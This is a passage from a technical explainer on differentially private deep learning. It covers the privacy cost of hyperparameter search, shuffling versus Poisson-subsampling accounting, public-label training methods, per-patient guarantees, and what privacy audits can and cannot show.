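| Paired t-test, p < 0.05 | 141 | 153 | 186 | 191 |

The t-test halves the false discoveries but still passes nearly one in five at ε = 0.5. A reader can't detect this from a table of means, so it helps when a paper reports every run or someone else has repeated the work.

Two other comparisons can mislead even without any selection. A method's accuracy can differ by one to two points between its JAX and PyTorch implementations. Gains from separate changes also don't reliably add up. Restoring the usual layer order in the shortcuts raised accuracy by 2.4 points over the baseline at ε = 8, but by only 0.3 when the network also used augmentation multiplicity.

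### Count the cost of tuning

Only three of the 11 papers included their hyperparameter search in the reported ε. The other eight chose a learning rate or clipping threshold by comparing runs on the private data, but reported the ε of only one run.

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show that the chosen value of a single setting can leak information about the training data. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a line, on 40 points. Its one setting controls how heavily misclassified points count. When they added eight outliers to one class, the best value was about 8. Without the outliers, raising the setting lowered accuracy. Anyone who sees the chosen value can therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data, even if the final model is private. Tuning without privacy and then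 training once with DP-SGD can leak information in the same way.

If every tuning run is itself private, the leak has a limit. But when someone runs m settings and publishes the best result, the worst-case cost is m times ε for pure differential privacy (δ = 0), and no analysis can improve on that. A random number of runs costs much less:

1. Draw the number of runs, K, from a chosen probability distribution.
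2. For each run, pick one of the candidate settings at random and train privately.
3. Release only the best model and its settings.

Liu and Talwar showed that if the number of runs, K, follows a geometric distribution, the total privacy loss is at most 3ε, whatever the average number of runs. Papernot and Steinke reduced this to 2ε with a logarithmic distribution. For DP-SGD, they found that a Poisson distribution did best when little budget was available for the search. These results cover only random search, so a search that uses earlier results to choose the next setting needs its own analysis.

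#### Why choosing the best run costs more than one run

*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that nearly reaches the limit of 3ε. A private algorithm with ε = 1 can return a good, middling or bad result. On one dataset it returns the good result 10% of the time and the middling one 0.27% of the time. On a neighbouring dataset it returns them 27% and 0.1% of the time. Both of these probabilities differ between the datasets by a factor of about e, which ε = 1 allows.

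Suppose we run it a random number of times, 1,000 on average, and keep the best result. We keep the middling result only if the good one never appears, so the probability of keeping it is 0.026% on the first dataset and 0.0013% on the second. The ratio is about 19, or ε = 2.96. One factor of e comes from the middling result's own probability, and almost two more come from the chance that the good result never appears in many runs.

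For DP-SGD, the same general accounting gives ε = 3.59 for the whole search when each run uses ε = 2, and 6.79 when each run uses ε = 4. If the ratio of about 1.8 also holds at smaller budgets, each run in a search with a total of ε = 1 gets about 0.55. By the Gaussian formula, three complete runs that share the budget also get about 0.55 each, so random selection would give each run a larger budget than sharing only when there are more than three candidates.

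Better accounting may recover part of the privacy budget. *Privacy-Computation trade-offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* (2024) proves that no general procedure can do significantly better, but Xiang and colleagues derive tighter bounds for the special case of DP-SGD. Another approach is to search for hyperparameters on small models and train the large one once. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) does this and adds the privacy budget of the search to that of the final run.

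Hyperparameter search on similar public data uses none of the privacy budget, so the first thing to check is which data the search used. If it used the private data, Papernot and Steinke suggest stating one guarantee for the final run and another for the whole process. It also matters whether the baseline had as many tuning runs as the new method, since tuning only the new method can produce an apparent gain at any ε.

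### Match the code to the accounting

Most accountants assume Poisson subsampling, but most training software shuffles the data and cuts it into equal-sized batches. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) found that the two sampling methods can give substantially different guarantees, and that many projects shuffle while reporting the ε for Poisson subsampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), an audit of shuffled training, found the same practice in state-of-the-art code.

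A worst-case calculation of the gap uses one pass over the data in 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, in which every record's gradient is −C except for one person's, which is +C. With shuffling, the person's record replaces another in a batch of fixed size, so that batch's sum is 2C higher than the others. If the person's gradient were zero, the sum would be C higher.

The attacker looks for any batch sum that is at least 4C above the usual value. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5C, so reaching this threshold takes noise of at least four standard deviations if the person's gradient is present and six if it is zero. The probabilities are about 0.00003 and 0.000000001. After allowing for δ, their ratio is about 22,000, so the true ε is at least 10. A single noisy release at σ = 0.5 without sampling has the same ε, so shuffling gives no privacy amplification here.

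Poisson accounting for the same σ and number of batches gives an ε of about 1.2. Someone who shuffled the data but reported that figure would be claiming that an observer's odds could rise to at most about 3 times their starting value, when in the worst case they could rise to 22,000 times.

The gap depends mainly on σ, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) describes it as significant when σ is small. The CIFAR-10 worked example, with σ = 15.1 at ε = 1, is much less affected than a run with σ below 1. A run can combine small σ with small ε only when the dataset is very large compared with the batch, which is also when Poisson subsampling is hardest to implement.

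#### Newer sampling schemes

Poisson subsampling is awkward because the batches vary in size. Balls-in-bins sampling, from the last section, also produces batches of varying size, but every record appears exactly once per pass. Random allocation generalises this by having each record take part in k of the t steps, chosen at random.

*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) uses more precise accounting and reports that, for plain DP-SGD, random allocation gives slightly stronger guarantees than Poisson subsampling in nearly all settings, at the same noise and average batch size. Earlier, in January 2026, *DP-λCGD* (2026) had described Poisson subsampling as having the strongest known guarantees. One likely reason for random allocation's advantage is that Poisson subsampling uses a record more than once in about 26% of passes, and these repeated uses, which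 random allocation rules out, leak the most.

Logging the batch sizes is a quick way to test existing code. In the CIFAR-10 example, Poisson batches should average 4,096 images with a standard deviation of about 61. If every batch has exactly 4,096 images, the code is shuffling or drawing fixed-size samples, and an ε computed for Poisson sampling doesn't apply.

### Compare what the guarantees protect

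The largest recent gain in accuracy at ε = 1 comes from a method that protects less than DP-SGD. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1 for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.4% for De and colleagues' version of DP-SGD. The method reached 88.61% at ε = 8, and the same network without privacy reached 92.35%.

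Their guarantee protects the images and treats the labels as public. This makes sense for some data, such as chest X-rays whose diagnoses already appear in a public registry. Rao and colleagues state that DP-SGD's protection is strictly stronger because it also covers the labels. A fair comparison therefore needs another method with public labels. At ε = 4, the closest one reached 78.37% and theirs reached 88.17%.

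#### How the Dirichlet method works

Their method adds randomness to the network's predictions instead of its gradients. One step runs as follows.

1. Form a batch by Poisson subsampling.
2. For each image, compute the network's output p, a list of class probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Replace p with a random list of probabilities, p̃, from a Dirichlet distribution. Two settings, r and α, control how closely p̃ follows p.
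4. Compute the loss from p̃ and the true label, then update the weights with the ordinary gradient.

No clipping is necessary, because two lists of probabilities can differ only by a limited amount, whatever the network. The random step shortens the average gradient with respect to the network's raw outputs without changing its direction, and a higher learning rate can make up for the shortening.

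#### A gap in the accounting

The privacy argument is that the p̃ values are private and the rest of the step uses only p̃, so further computation can't weaken the guarantee. But the gradient in step 4 uses more than p̃. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of an error signal, which depends on p̃, and the values entering that layer, which come straight from the image with no clipping or noise.

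For example, suppose a single-layer network is trained on images, and only one patient's image has a nonzero value in its top-left pixel. For every other image, the gradient for the weights attached to that pixel is exactly zero, so these weights move only when the patient's image is in the batch. The random draw changes how far they move, but an attacker who compares the model before and after the step can still see that they moved. Standard accounting assumes that an attacker can make this comparison, and no small ε allows the attacker to detect the patient's image so reliably.

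On this reading, the stated ε covers the randomised predictions but not the trained weights, which a user would release. The 82.96% is then not a result at ε = 1, even if the labels are public. This objection comes from following the algorithm as written and is not a published finding, and a proof that bounds the whole gradient could answer it. An audit with an image like the patient's would be an easy way to test it.

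*An Adaptive Technique for Neural Network Training with Private Features and Public Labels* (Monir, Fauzan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the earlier public-label method, raises a similar question. The method clips the output of the second-to-last layer and adds Gaussian noise. The gradient for the last layer then uses only noisy values, but the gradients for all the earlier layers still use the raw image. Freezing those layers at weights from public data would close this gap. The paper's pseudocode also divides the data into batches, while its privacy accountant assumes Poisson subsampling.

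The same test works for any method that adds noise somewhere other than the gradient. The test is whether every path from a private record to the released weights passes through the clipping and the noise.

#### Examples and people

Most results above protect single examples, so a person who contributed several gets a weaker guarantee. If a run has ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 per example, and a patient contributed ten scans, the group rule from the first section gives that patient ε = 10 but a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. Gaussian accounting still gives a usable guarantee, because μ grows only tenfold, from 0.268 to 2.68, which corresponds to ε ≈ 14 at the original δ.

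To protect patients directly, training can combine all of a patient's gradients in a step into one vector and clip that vector to length C. The sampling must then choose patients instead of scans, and the noise calculation must use the number of patients instead of images. For CheXpert, n falls from 224,316 images to about 65,000 patients, and the noise vector averaged over a run becomes about 3.4 times as long at the same ε. Accuracy at ε = 1 per image is therefore weak evidence of the accuracy possible at ε = 1 per patient.

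### Ask whether ε must be so small

If real attacks extract much less information than the bound permits, a larger ε might protect people well enough and avoid most of the accuracy loss. The main evidence on how much attacks extract comes from audits.

In an audit, a tester trains a model many times, with and without a chosen record, and an attacker guesses which runs included it. Suppose the attacker reports the record in 20% of the runs that used it and 5% of the runs that didn't. With a negligible δ, differential privacy requires the ratio of these rates to be at most e^ε, so ε must be at least ln 4, or 1.39. An actual audit also allows for statistical error in the two rates.

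Xiang and colleagues audited a complete hyperparameter search, using a record whose gradient they designed to be easy to detect. With ordinary training images and validation data, they found lower bounds on the whole search's ε of 1.0 to 1.4 when each run had ε = 2, and about 1.9 to 2.1 when each run had ε = 4. These bounds are about half to two thirds of the ε that theory allows for a single run. The attacker did even worse when the test record was a natural image.

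They then tested a worst case, in which the training set held no records other than the target and the attacker controlled how the search scored the models. The lower bounds rose to as much as 2.4 and 4.7, slightly above the budget of a single run. So the bound for DP-SGD is nearly tight in the worst case, and the protection seen in realistic audits comes from the other records, whose gradients make the target harder to find. That protection depends on the dataset, and nobody has proved how much a particular dataset provides.

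Another argument for adding less noise is that standard accounting assumes the attacker sees the model after every step, while many organisations release only the final one. The survey by Bao and Bindschaedler describes several analyses of this setting. Feldman and colleagues showed that withholding the intermediate models can strengthen the guarantee, and Chourasia and colleagues, followed by Ye and Shokri, proved tighter bounds for this setting.

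These bounds assume properties of the loss, such as convexity, that deep networks don't satisfy. They suit a linear classifier on fixed features, which is already one of the better choices at small ε. Even there the gain looks modest. The survey lists 69.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 for this line of work, the same as a ScatterNet CNN reached under ordinary accounting. The bounds also stop applying if anyone publishes checkpoints or shares updates between hospitals during training.

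#### The case for the worst-case bound

An audit gives a lower bound on leakage. Audits are valuable for testing a new method because a lower bound above the claimed ε shows that the code or the proof is wrong. A low result means only that the attack failed on the record tested. The people most at risk are often unusual, like the outliers in Papernot and Steinke's example, and an audit of typical records can miss them. A formal bound covers them as well as attacks that nobody has invented yet, which matters because a released model can't be recalled when a new attack appears.

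According to the same survey, Hu and colleagues found what they call empirical privacy variance: models with the same theoretical guarantee can leak very different amounts in practice, depending on the training settings. Someone who searches for the most accurate settings at a fixed ε might therefore choose ones that also leak more, and the reported ε would not change.

A fair comparison uses the same ε for the old and new methods and the same audit, with the same test records. An organisation that trains a model for its own staff and has promised no privacy bound can reasonably decide that ε = 8 and a clean audit are enough, but one that has promised patients a bound of ε = 1 still has to prove that the bound holds.
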